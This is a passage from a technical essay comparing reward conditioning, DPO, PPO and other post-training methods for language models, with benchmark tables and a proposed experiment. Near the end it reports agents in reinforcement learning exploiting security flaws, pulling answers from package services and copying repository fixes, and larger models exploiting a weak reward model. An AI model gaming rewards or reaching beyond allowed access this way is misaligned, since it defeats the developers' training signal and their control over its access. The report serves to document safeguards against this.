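| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after extra SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO became safer at each step that brought its training data closer to the model's own output. The iterative runs started from the model with extra SFT, sampled new responses from it and ranked them with a learned reward model. After two rounds, DPO matched PPO on safety but still scored more than seven points lower on helpfulness than the PPO run with the same extra SFT, so fresh samples cannot be the whole explanation.

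The results on dialogue were similarly split. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, a reward model not used in training scored SFT at 0.532, DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Iteration closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO by 42% to 30%, and PPO to iterative DPO by 36% to 28%, so by this measure iteration closed only a third of the gap.

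Iterating DPO barely helped in code generation. The reward came from running each program on test cases, so there was no learned reward model to introduce errors. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%. Ordinary DPO solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless code fragments.

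Two details weaken this evidence for the loss. On APPS, another set of programming problems, the model often failed to write a single correct program. Xu and colleagues then used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so some of iterative DPO's training data was not fresh. PPO also needed a good deal of tuning to beat iterative DPO. The 34B model solved 38.6% of introductory APPS problems after SFT, 34.2% after iterative DPO, and 18.0% after a baseline PPO run with small batches. Normalizing the advantages (the gaps between a response's reward and the critic's estimate) brought PPO to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%.

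### PPO and DPO on matched data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, gave both methods the same labelled preferences and the same starting model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2. They used five datasets of up to 60,908 examples and tested on 11 benchmarks in six categories. PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points out of 100 and by 0.7 on average. The difference was statistically significant.

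| Category | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's safety lead over DPO comes almost entirely from one dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena. Training on those votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. The loss of truthfulness matches PPO's low TruthfulQA score in *HelpSteer2*.

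The dataset mattered far more than the method. DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 after training on Chatbot Arena data to 61.0 after training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset. That 6.3-point range is nine times PPO's average lead of 0.7 points. Ivison and colleagues matched the labelled data, but PPO also trained on its own responses, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from the loss and how much from the source of the responses.

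### Changing only the source

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the source of the gap by using the same loss, identity preference optimization (IPO, a relative of DPO), for offline and online training. The offline runs learned from existing pairs of responses. In the online runs, the current model wrote both responses, and a preference model trained on the existing pairs picked the better one. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human judgement, and the models being trained had 770 million parameters.

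At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training had a higher win rate than offline training on all four datasets, with the clearest lead on summarization and helpfulness. The setup favored offline training, because the team pooled offline results over many settings but used a single configuration online. But they tested on prompts from the training set, so the result is weak evidence about new prompts.

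Next they saved all the responses sampled during the online run, shuffled them, and trained offline on exactly the same responses in the new order. Training on the shuffled data helped IPO very little, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where the shuffled run came close to the online one. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples only have to come from roughly the current model.

Offline IPO improved only slightly on SFT even when its training pairs came from the final online model, which had a high win rate. IPO learns from the contrast between two responses, and both responses in these pairs came from a model very different from the one being trained. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better.

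The experiment closest to conditioning used the Best-of-2 loss, which is SFT on the better response of each pair. This is filtered SFT on the label "won the comparison", so it has the same target as conditioning on that label. Online training again beat offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. But this time, training on the shuffled online samples matched the online run's trade-off between KL divergence and win rate. So for a supervised loss, the choice of responses in the data seemed to matter, but their order hardly did. A developer would still have to run online training first to get such a dataset.

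The gap between offline and online IPO shrank only slowly as Tang and colleagues scaled the trained model up to 11 billion parameters. That is small by current standards, so their results don't show whether the gap closes at larger sizes.

### How much of the gain comes from the reward model?

The advantage of fresh samples is puzzling, because they contain no new human judgements. A reward model trained on a set of preferences cannot contain more information about what people want than the preferences themselves. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that offline and online training produce the same model under idealized conditions, including perfect optimization and a reward model that can represent exactly the same reward functions as the language model.

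A further experiment trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss both offline and online. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest became the new preference pair. GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries to those of offline models trained with the same settings for the same number of gradient steps. Online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data.

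Adding more fresh samples did not explain the gain, since nearly tripling the data with new prompts barely changed the win rate. The reward model did seem to matter. It predicted held-out preferences better than a language model trained to express the same preferences through its own probabilities, even though both started from the same checkpoint and used the same data. A much smaller reward model was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries. Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so training can learn a reward model from the available preferences, and reinforcement learning then only has to find a language model that scores highly on it. They reasonably present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

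One of their results supports the idea that the source of the data matters. When the preference data came from the SFT model, online DPO starting from that model lost its advantage and did about as well as offline DPO. In that case, the offline data were as close to the model as the online data. Another online round starting from the DPO model still helped.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) measured how much of the gain comes from the reward model. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues using DPO, three rounds of iterative DPO, and an offline method called DP3O. DP3O trains a separate preference model and mixes its predicted probabilities into the DPO labels, so a pair might be labelled 80% to 20% instead of as a clear win. A larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences and judged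 the results. Each win rate is averaged over comparisons with the SFT model's responses and with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Win rate, clean labels | Win rate, 30% of labels flipped | Win rate, 45% flipped | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

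With clean labels, DP3O closes half the gap without fresh samples. Zhang and colleagues call it comparable to iterative DPO. The two are close when judged against the SFT model's responses (82.7% versus 84.3%) but not against the dataset's preferred responses (53.2% versus 61.1%).

Fresh samples also did not help immediately. Each round used a third of the prompts, and after round two iterative DPO, at 61.8%, was still behind offline DPO. With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO ended up far worse than offline DPO because each round trained the model further on the preference model's mistakes.

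### What this means for conditioning

Conditioning avoids DPO's problem with unseen responses. In Xu and colleagues' counterexample, a model can minimize the DPO loss while giving a probability of 0.9 to a response missing from the training data. The conditioning loss is lowest when the model, given the label "good", assigns the good response a probability of 1. This model assigns it at most 0.1, which adds at least 2.3 to the loss.

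Conditioning should also benefit directly from a dataset of strong responses, since supervised training teaches the model to imitate them. This may be why SteerLM did well on Daring Anteater. Offline IPO could not benefit in this way from the pairs generated by Tang and colleagues' final online model.

One-pass conditioning is limited because its loss never includes the model's own output. Suppose a model is asked for a response with helpfulness 4, starts well and then invents a citation. If no response in the dataset contains that mistake, no label connects it with a low score. In iterative conditioning, a scorer labels the model's response, and the next round of training teaches the model to associate such responses with low scores if the scorer caught the invented citation, or with high scores if it missed it.

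Each round of fresh samples also concentrates conditioning's target more on high-reward outputs, whereas DPO's target stays the same if its reference model is fixed. A gain from iterative conditioning may therefore come from this change in target, from correcting the model's mistakes, or from both.

Part of the reward model's benefit is available without sampling. SteerLM relabels its whole dataset with a trained predictor, much as DP3O relabels its pairs, but the conditioned baseline in the KTO experiment used the raw preference labels. Predictor labels would have helped that baseline if the half-gap result carried over to conditioned training, but nobody has shown that it does.

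A conditioned model could even supply its own reward. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, ran PPO with the log ratio between an SFT model's probability for a response and the pretrained model's as the reward. Their Mistral 7B model averaged 32.4 over four benchmarks, against 30.0 after SFT, though the loss, the source and the prompts all changed together. For a conditioned model, the matching quantity is

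$$\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x,a)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)} \approx \log P(a\mid x,y) - \log P(a\mid x)$$

where the denominator comes from a model trained on the same responses without labels. The right-hand side is the reward that conditioning already optimizes implicitly, shifted by a constant for each prompt, so PPO could go on maximizing it on fresh samples.

### Sampling or loss?

In dialogue and summarization, the evidence better supports fresh samples as the source of the gain. Tang et al. and Swamy et al. both found that training with fresh samples worked better than training without them when the loss was held fixed. Two rounds of new samples also brought DPO up to PPO's level on safety. Quark, which samples throughout training, matched or slightly outperformed PPO.

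The KTO experiment is the main evidence that the loss matters. DPO beat conditioning there at the larger model sizes although both used fixed responses, so the source of the responses cannot explain the result. The one-bit label and the learning rate might explain it. The code results also suggest that the loss matters, subject to the reservations about iterative DPO's data and PPO's tuning. Tang and colleagues' results on shuffled data suggest that the effects of the loss and the response source interact, since the same responses were enough for a supervised loss but not for IPO.

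One-pass conditioning matched PPO in Hu and colleagues' test and on MT-Bench in *HelpSteer2*, although only PPO trained on its own responses. This fits poorly with the idea that the gain comes from fresh samples. Conditioning may make better use of fixed data than DPO does, but these tests were also too imprecise to detect a lead as small as the one Ivison and colleagues measured.

### An experiment that would separate them

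A clean test would cross four losses with two sources. Every run would start from the same SFT model, of perhaps 8 billion parameters, and use the same frozen reward model and the same 20,000 prompts. With ten responses per prompt, each run would train on 200,000 scored responses, the number that Wang and colleagues sampled for iterative DPO. Each loss would receive the scores in its own form:

| Loss | What it learns from the ten scored responses |
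|---|---|
| Conditioning | All ten, labelled by quintile within the prompt, with the top label requested at inference |
| Filtered SFT | The top two |
| DPO | The highest- and lowest-scoring response, as a pair |
| Policy gradient | All ten, weighted by their distance from the prompt's average score |

In the fixed condition, the SFT model would generate all 200,000 responses before training. In the fresh condition, the current model would generate them in five rounds of 4,000 prompts each. Fixed responses are a problem for the policy gradient because the model being trained moves away from the SFT model that generated them. The policy gradient would therefore need a correction, such as the clipping in the KTO experiment's PPO variant.

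A third set of runs would repeat Tang and colleagues' shuffling test by training all four losses on the saved and shuffled samples from one of the fresh runs. If a loss then matches its own fresh run, its performance depends on which responses it is trained on, not on when they are used. A smaller control would train conditioning and DPO on an existing preference dataset twice, once with the human labels and once with the reward model's, to measure what the reward model adds by itself.

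The comparison would also need four safeguards:

- The researchers should compare win rates at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Otherwise a difference in sharpness, which five rounds of conditioning produce automatically, would look like a difference between losses.
- Each loss should get the same number of tuning runs. Three changes to PPO were worth 26 points on introductory APPS problems.
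- The judges should be people, or a model that had no part in the training. One of the tasks should have answers that a program can check, since dialogue and code gave such different results.
- The test needs enough prompts. To detect a true win rate of 53% against 50% with 80% power takes about 2,200 prompts, and a rate of 55% takes about 800. Three random seeds per run would show how much the results vary from one training run to the next.

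If the source of the samples explains most of the difference, all four runs on fresh samples would beat all four on fixed samples, with similar scores within each group. If the loss matters more, the losses would rank in the same order whether the samples are fresh or fixed. Conditioning and filtered SFT have the same target on fixed samples, so any gap between them there would measure what the model learns from the poorer responses.

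## Why do production models rely on DPO and reinforcement learning instead?

Reports on the Nemotron, Olmo and DeepSeek models of 2025 and 2026 describe SFT, sometimes DPO, and then reinforcement learning. None describes reward conditioning as the main method, and even NVIDIA, which developed SteerLM, has switched to reinforcement learning. The best-documented reason is that reinforcement learning greatly improves results on tasks that a program can check, especially those where the model uses tools over many steps. Nobody knows whether conditioning would have done worse on those tasks, because NVIDIA left it out of its later comparison of methods. Developers still use conditioning, combined with reinforcement learning, for the reasoning-effort settings of some current models.

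### What the laboratories report

Three developers of open models describe their training in enough detail to compare: NVIDIA in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026); the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in *Olmo 3* (2025); and DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). All of their models go through SFT first.

| Model | Training after SFT |
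|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, RLHF, then checkable rewards again |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | DPO, then a variant of GRPO with checkable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | GRPO with checkable rewards, then on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models |
| DeepSeek-V4 | GRPO for each specialist model, then on-policy distillation into one model |
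| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Checkable rewards and RLHF together, then on-policy distillation from specialist models |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |

A checkable reward comes from a test with a definite result, such as running a program on its test cases or comparing an answer with the known one. In NVIDIA's maths and science training, another language model compares the answers.

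On-policy distillation is the newest of these stages. The model being trained (the student) writes a response, and a specialist model (the teacher) supplies the probability it would have given each token. The update weights each token by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3, the weight is +0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.6 and −1.10 when the teacher gives it 0.1. Like PPO, this method is online, but it gives each token its own signal instead of one score for the whole response.

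*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports how much post-training data Olmo 3 used. The Think model, which reasons at length before it answers, trained on about 200,000 preference pairs with DPO, then on 105,000 prompts with reinforcement learning, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The Instruct model trained on about 2.2 million SFT examples and 260,000 preference pairs before the same reinforcement learning stage. Ai2 also trained versions that go from pretraining to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO.

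*HelpSteer3-Preference* briefly cites Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek's models as examples of RLHF in leading open-weight models.

Makers of closed models disclose less. OpenAI named PPO as the method behind InstructGPT in 2022. *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists to label data, but those labels could train a reward model, form pairs for DPO or serve as conditioning labels. In *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Nathan Lambert, who worked on *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, wrote that he had heard off the record that PPO can beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". He cautioned that the people he spoke with had not said which benchmarks they used. The post doesn't mention conditioning, so a closed laboratory could be using it without outsiders knowing.

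### How NVIDIA moved away from SteerLM

NVIDIA built chat models with SteerLM in 2023, first with 43 billion parameters and then on Llama 2 70B. In June 2024 it compared SteerLM with DPO and PPO on Llama 3 70B, with the mixed results described earlier. Four months later, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a new comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that did not include a reward-conditioned model. The paper uses the name SteerLM only for a type of reward model that predicts ratings.

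Every run started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already aligned. DPO trained on 6,766 response pairs, and annotators had rated how strongly they preferred the better response in each pair, from 1 (slightly) to 3 (much). The margin DPO variant requires a wider gap between the two responses when the preference is strong, and the scaled DPO variant multiplies the pair's loss by the preference strength. PPO and REINFORCE used prompts from the same dataset, but the model being trained wrote the responses and the team's best reward model scored them.

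REINFORCE is an older, simpler policy gradient method than PPO and has no critic. The model writes four responses to a prompt, and the update weights each one by its reward minus the average reward of the other three. Rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 5 give weights of −2, −0.67, −0.67 and +3.33. These are twice the weights GRPO would give the same responses, so NVIDIA's later change to GRPO was a small step.

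| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 (standard error) | Arena-Hard (95% interval) | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (starting point) | 8.22 | 38.1 (0.90) | 55.7 (−2.9, +2.7) | 1,729 |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 (1.66) | 52.8 (−2.7, +2.7) | 1,502 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 (1.67) | 52.6 (−2.7, +2.8) | 1,497 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 (1.68) | 52.9 (−2.4, +3.1) | 1,515 |
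| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 (1.76) | 58.6 (−2.9, +2.5) | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 (1.65) | 85.0 (−1.5, +1.5) | 2,200 |

REINFORCE gained 29 points on Arena-Hard and nearly 20 on AlpacaEval, far more than any other method. PPO gained only 2.9 points on Arena-Hard, within the margin of error, and tied with scaled DPO on MT-Bench. So the table is much stronger evidence for REINFORCE than for online training in general. Wang and colleagues suspect PPO's critic caused its weak results, since its learned estimate of the expected reward can be biased and unstable. They also had to run PPO in two rounds, restarting from the best checkpoint of the first.

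Part of the lead may come from other differences. The online runs used more human data, because their reward model was trained on the HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings as well as the preferences, while DPO used only the preferences. REINFORCE's responses are also 27% longer than the starting model's, and Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length. The gain is still large on AlpacaEval, which does. The extra text is sometimes useful. Only the REINFORCE model correctly counted the r's in "strawberry", which it did by listing the letters one by one. Wang and colleagues also warn that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, may be too weak to rate such strong models reliably.

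In 2025 NVIDIA released HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of 40,476 pairs of responses to general, science, coding and multilingual prompts. Annotators chose the better response in each pair and gave a short reason, but did not score separate attributes. The dataset therefore suits reward models for reinforcement learning but not SteerLM's predictor, which learns from attribute scores. The best ordinary reward model trained on it reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The previous best was about 70%. NVIDIA then used such models to guide the reinforcement learning runs whose compute is reported in the section on cost.

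The Nemotron 3 models added checkable rewards. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA trained on every type of task at once, because training on a single type often lowered scores on other benchmarks, and those scores never recovered. By *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, there were so many task types that each supplied few samples per batch, so NVIDIA trained separate specialist models and distilled them into one.

The latest recipe, for Nemotron 3.5 Super, trains one of these specialists, the alignment teacher, mainly with RLHF. A generative reward model compares each of the teacher's responses with a fixed response from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. This teacher supplies 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second. The smaller Lightning model is still trained with reinforcement learning, but without distillation.

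### Rewards that a program can check

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports scores after each stage, which shows where reinforcement learning helped. All the scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | After two rounds of distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TauBench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 |
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 |
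| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| OmniScience (avoiding invented answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 81.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 |

Reinforcement learning added 27 points in customer service and nearly 17 in web research, but only about two on programming problems and none in olympiad mathematics. SFT had already included about 3.7 million mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek's models, so perhaps little was left to gain there. The large gains were in behaviour such as using tools, following instructions and declining to answer when unsure.

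In several domains, the SFT column is also a rough stand-in for conditioning, because NVIDIA filtered much of its SFT data and filtered SFT has the same target as conditioning on the top label. NVIDIA kept the chat response that a reward model rated highest, used rejection sampling for code, and discarded software repairs that ended without a valid submission. A conditioned model could also have learned something from the failures, but it would have needed to learn a great deal from them to make up 27 points.

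Reward conditioning works well on maths problems with known answers, because a checkable reward removes most of the label noise that weakens it. The problem of rewarding luck returns in agent tasks, where the model acts through tools, because a web search may turn up the right page by chance. Reinforcement learning suffers less from this, since a reckless strategy that fails most of the time earns a low average reward.

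Reinforcement learning also lets a developer penalize part of a response, whereas an ordinary reward label covers the whole response. When a software-repair attempt contained a malformed tool call, NVIDIA gave a negative weight to only the offending tokens. It ignored attempts that ran out of time, because a timeout is weak evidence of whether the steps taken were good.

Supervised training still contributed a good part of the gain. Before distillation, NVIDIA briefly fine-tuned the student on data from the specialists' training. The student's BrowseComp score then rose from 31.0 to 44.4, compared with only 33.0 without this step. Distillation from fresh samples did little when the student rarely produced attempts that the teacher could judge.

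*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also reports similar gains on agent tasks, with scores on coding-agent benchmarks that keep rising as reinforcement learning continues. Neither company's report includes a reward-conditioned model for comparison, so the claim that conditioning could not have produced these gains is an inference.

### Reward models and labels

Reward conditioning does not reduce the need for human labels compared with RLHF, as the SteerLM recipes show. On a fixed scale like SteerLM's, the labels must also be comparable across prompts, so that a response marked 4 is about equally good whatever the question.

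Wang and colleagues found that the reward models best suited to RLHF lack this property. On RewardBench, an earlier benchmark similar to RM-Bench, a SteerLM-style model that predicts five attributes had an accuracy of 92.4%, and one that predicts only helpfulness had 93.0%. Further training the helpfulness-only model on preferences with the Bradley–Terry method raised its accuracy to 93.7%, and then adjusting its weights raised it to 94.1%. The final model's scores for the benchmark's responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. As with any Bradley–Terry model, these scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. The SteerLM-style models' scores stay close to the 0-to-4 scale of the ratings, where 4 means "perfectly helpful".

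Ratings also miss distinctions that people can make. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness score on a scale from 0 to 4, annotators still consistently preferred one of them. Preference pairs record these differences.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend ratings-based models for filtering SFT data, where a developer wants an absolute threshold, and Bradley–Terry models for RLHF. Uncalibrated scores may have counted against conditioning at NVIDIA, though this is only an inference. ALT avoids the problem by ranking responses within each prompt, which works with any reward model.

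Since then, reward models have moved even further from fixed labels. *DeepSeek-V4* no longer uses separate scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model being trained judges responses against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answers together.

### DPO and the state of the software

DPO was as simple as conditioning, needed about the same resources, and had gained attention and software support. Interconnects described the chat models trained with DPO in late 2023 as the last major breakthrough in open alignment, and TRL, a popular open library, already had seven loss functions for its DPO trainer alone. Public data also suited DPO. *HelpSteer3-Preference* lists nine general-purpose preference datasets released between 2022 and 2025. DPO can use a preference pair as it is, whereas conditioning needs a label for each response,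 and conditioning on the crude "good" and "bad" labels that a pair yields directly did poorly in the KTO experiment.

DPO's popularity is documented, and it is reasonable to infer that it helped crowd out reward conditioning. Olmo 3's training still includes a low-compute offline stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. Conditioning could be an alternative for that stage, but Olmo 3 uses DPO.

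Software explains the later rise of reinforcement learning better than it explains why conditioning failed. In the 2024 post, Lambert reported that prominent colleagues considered all the open tools for large-scale RLHF "largely broken". Conditioning runs on ordinary SFT software, so it should have been most attractive then, yet open developers chose DPO. Two years later, software was less of an obstacle. Each reinforcement learning update for Nemotron 3 Ultra trains on 8,192 responses, as many as the entire PPO run used in the first HelpSteer2 comparison, and each response can run to tens of thousands of tokens. DeepSeek runs millions of isolated test environments at once for its agents, with more than 2,500 on a single machine.

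Reinforcement learning at this scale also creates problems that a fixed dataset would avoid. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA deleted the later history of each code repository and blocked downloads from GitHub so that agents couldn't copy the official fix. DeepSeek reports that agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws or looked for answers in the services that deliver software packages. NVIDIA also found that larger models are better at exploiting a weak reward model, so it built its reward model from Ultra itself. Both companies took on this extra work to keep using reinforcement learning, which suggests that they value its results highly.

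Another reason is that better data may help more than a new algorithm. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* deliberately uses a standard recipe, attributes essentially all of its gains to better data and training environments, and states that work on these currently yields far more than work on new training algorithms. Lambert made a related point in 2024, observing that variants of an algorithm usually differ less than datasets do and calling for deeper work on fewer algorithms. A developer who agrees has little reason to reconsider its choice of method. This reason is documented, but for algorithms in general rather than conditioning in particular.

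### Control without a reward label

SteerLM's other advantage was control, much of which prompts now provide. For example, DeepSeek-V4's most thorough reasoning mode relies partly on a plain-English instruction to check its logic against every alternative. The experiments with ordinary prompting described earlier also suggest that prompts can provide this control. Laboratories may have dropped reward labels because prompts were good enough, but this is an inference, since none has said so.

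Some of the control over response qualities has moved into the reward model. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA trained its reward model to judge two responses by principles the developer writes into its input. After each round of RLHF, the team looked for weaknesses in the chat model and could then reward different qualities in the next round without training a new reward model. The developer therefore sets the balance of qualities, whereas the user sets it with SteerLM.

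### Was conditioning worse, or only untested?

In comparisons from 2023 and 2024, conditioning never showed a consistent advantage in quality. The best conditioned version of Llama 3 70B scored 0.12 above Meta's chat version on MT-Bench, while the REINFORCE model scored 0.76 above the chat version of Llama 3.1. The two figures are not directly comparable, because NVIDIA started the conditioned model from Meta's pretrained base model and the REINFORCE model from one that Meta had already aligned. Still, a developer who saw both results in late 2024 would have had good reason to pursue REINFORCE.

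The case that conditioning was under-tested is also strong. Wang and colleagues had the reward models, data and software to add a SteerLM run from the same starting model to their comparison, and it would have taken little extra work. The KTO experiment tested conditioning with a one-bit label and a learning rate chosen for DPO. Iterative conditioning has published results only on models of at most 6 billion parameters, so claims that it fails on large models are untested.

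NVIDIA's choice still carries some weight because its researchers invented SteerLM, wrote the software for it and knew how to tune it. The company had an interest in the method's success, but stopped using it within about a year of introducing it. Its researchers may have run unpublished tests, or they may simply have followed the better result. I consider this moderate evidence against one-pass conditioning as a main method and very weak evidence about iterative conditioning.

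### Reasoning effort

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and developers let users choose how much. More reasoning often improves answers but takes longer and costs more. Conditioning suits this choice because the best balance differs between users.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* documents the clearest case. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek adds a line to the system prompt that gives the requested effort $b$ as a number from 1 to 100. The model writes several responses at each effort level, and each response earns its usual reward minus a penalty for length:

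$$\text{penalty} = \min\Big\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\Big\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length and $C_{\max}$ caps the deduction. The deduction per token, $k(b)$, falls as the requested effort rises, and $\tau$ controls how quickly. The update compares a response only with others to the same prompt at the same effort.

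Suppose the lowest effort level is 50, $\tau$ is 25, $k_0$ is 0.4 and the reference length is 10,000 tokens. These values are invented. The model can reason for 10,000 tokens and be right 50% of the time, or for 20,000 tokens and be right 70% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.

| Effort | Average reward, 10,000 tokens | Average reward, 20,000 tokens | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
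| 50 | 0.10 | −0.10 | Short |
| 75 | 0.35 | 0.41 | Long, narrowly |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.59 | Long |

A SteerLM label describes the response that follows it. DeepSeek's number instead changes the model's reward, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give the best response under that reward. Hybrid methods that write the user's preference weights into the prompt use the same design, and in DeepSeek's case the two rewards are correctness and brevity.

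Since September 2026, DeepSeek's public service has offered three levels (low, high and max), which stand for 50, 75 and 100. Users can switch between them without any change to the model. The previous generation needed more training to offer a similar choice. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained separate specialists for its reasoning modes, each with its own length penalty, and then combined them.

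NVIDIA combines supervised conditioning with reinforcement learning. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA first trained the model's low-effort mode on examples written by GPT-OSS-120B, then improved the mode with reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-120B is an open OpenAI model with its own low-effort mode, and its examples made up 2% of the more than 7 million used for SFT. NVIDIA developed Nemotron 3 Ultra's medium-effort mode the same way. The first step resembles one-pass conditioning, except that the label indicates a style of working rather than a level of quality.

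The switch that turns reasoning off also comes from SFT. NVIDIA removed the reasoning from a random 10% of the examples for Nemotron 3 Nano and 3% for Nemotron 3 Super. Whether an example contains reasoning is about the easiest label to learn, because it is a yes-or-no fact that doesn't depend on an annotator's rating or a reward model's score.

NVIDIA's models also accept a limit on the number of reasoning tokens, which needs no label. Software enforces this limit exactly. When the model reaches it, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model answers from what it has so far (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). To prepare Nemotron 3 Nano for this, NVIDIA cut off the reasoning at a random point in about 3% of the training examples and left the answers intact.

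Effort labels are less dependable. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and concluded that effort levels are not reliably ordered. Higher effort often solved more tasks, but it could fail on tasks that lower effort solved, and it cost much more on simple tasks that every level solved. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either, because agents then took more steps and reprocessed their growing history at each step. DeepSeek's penalty counts reasoning tokens, so by itself it would not discourage those extra steps. The study recommends that providers state what each level controls, including the token budget and the number of steps. Users could then check whether a setting matches its label.
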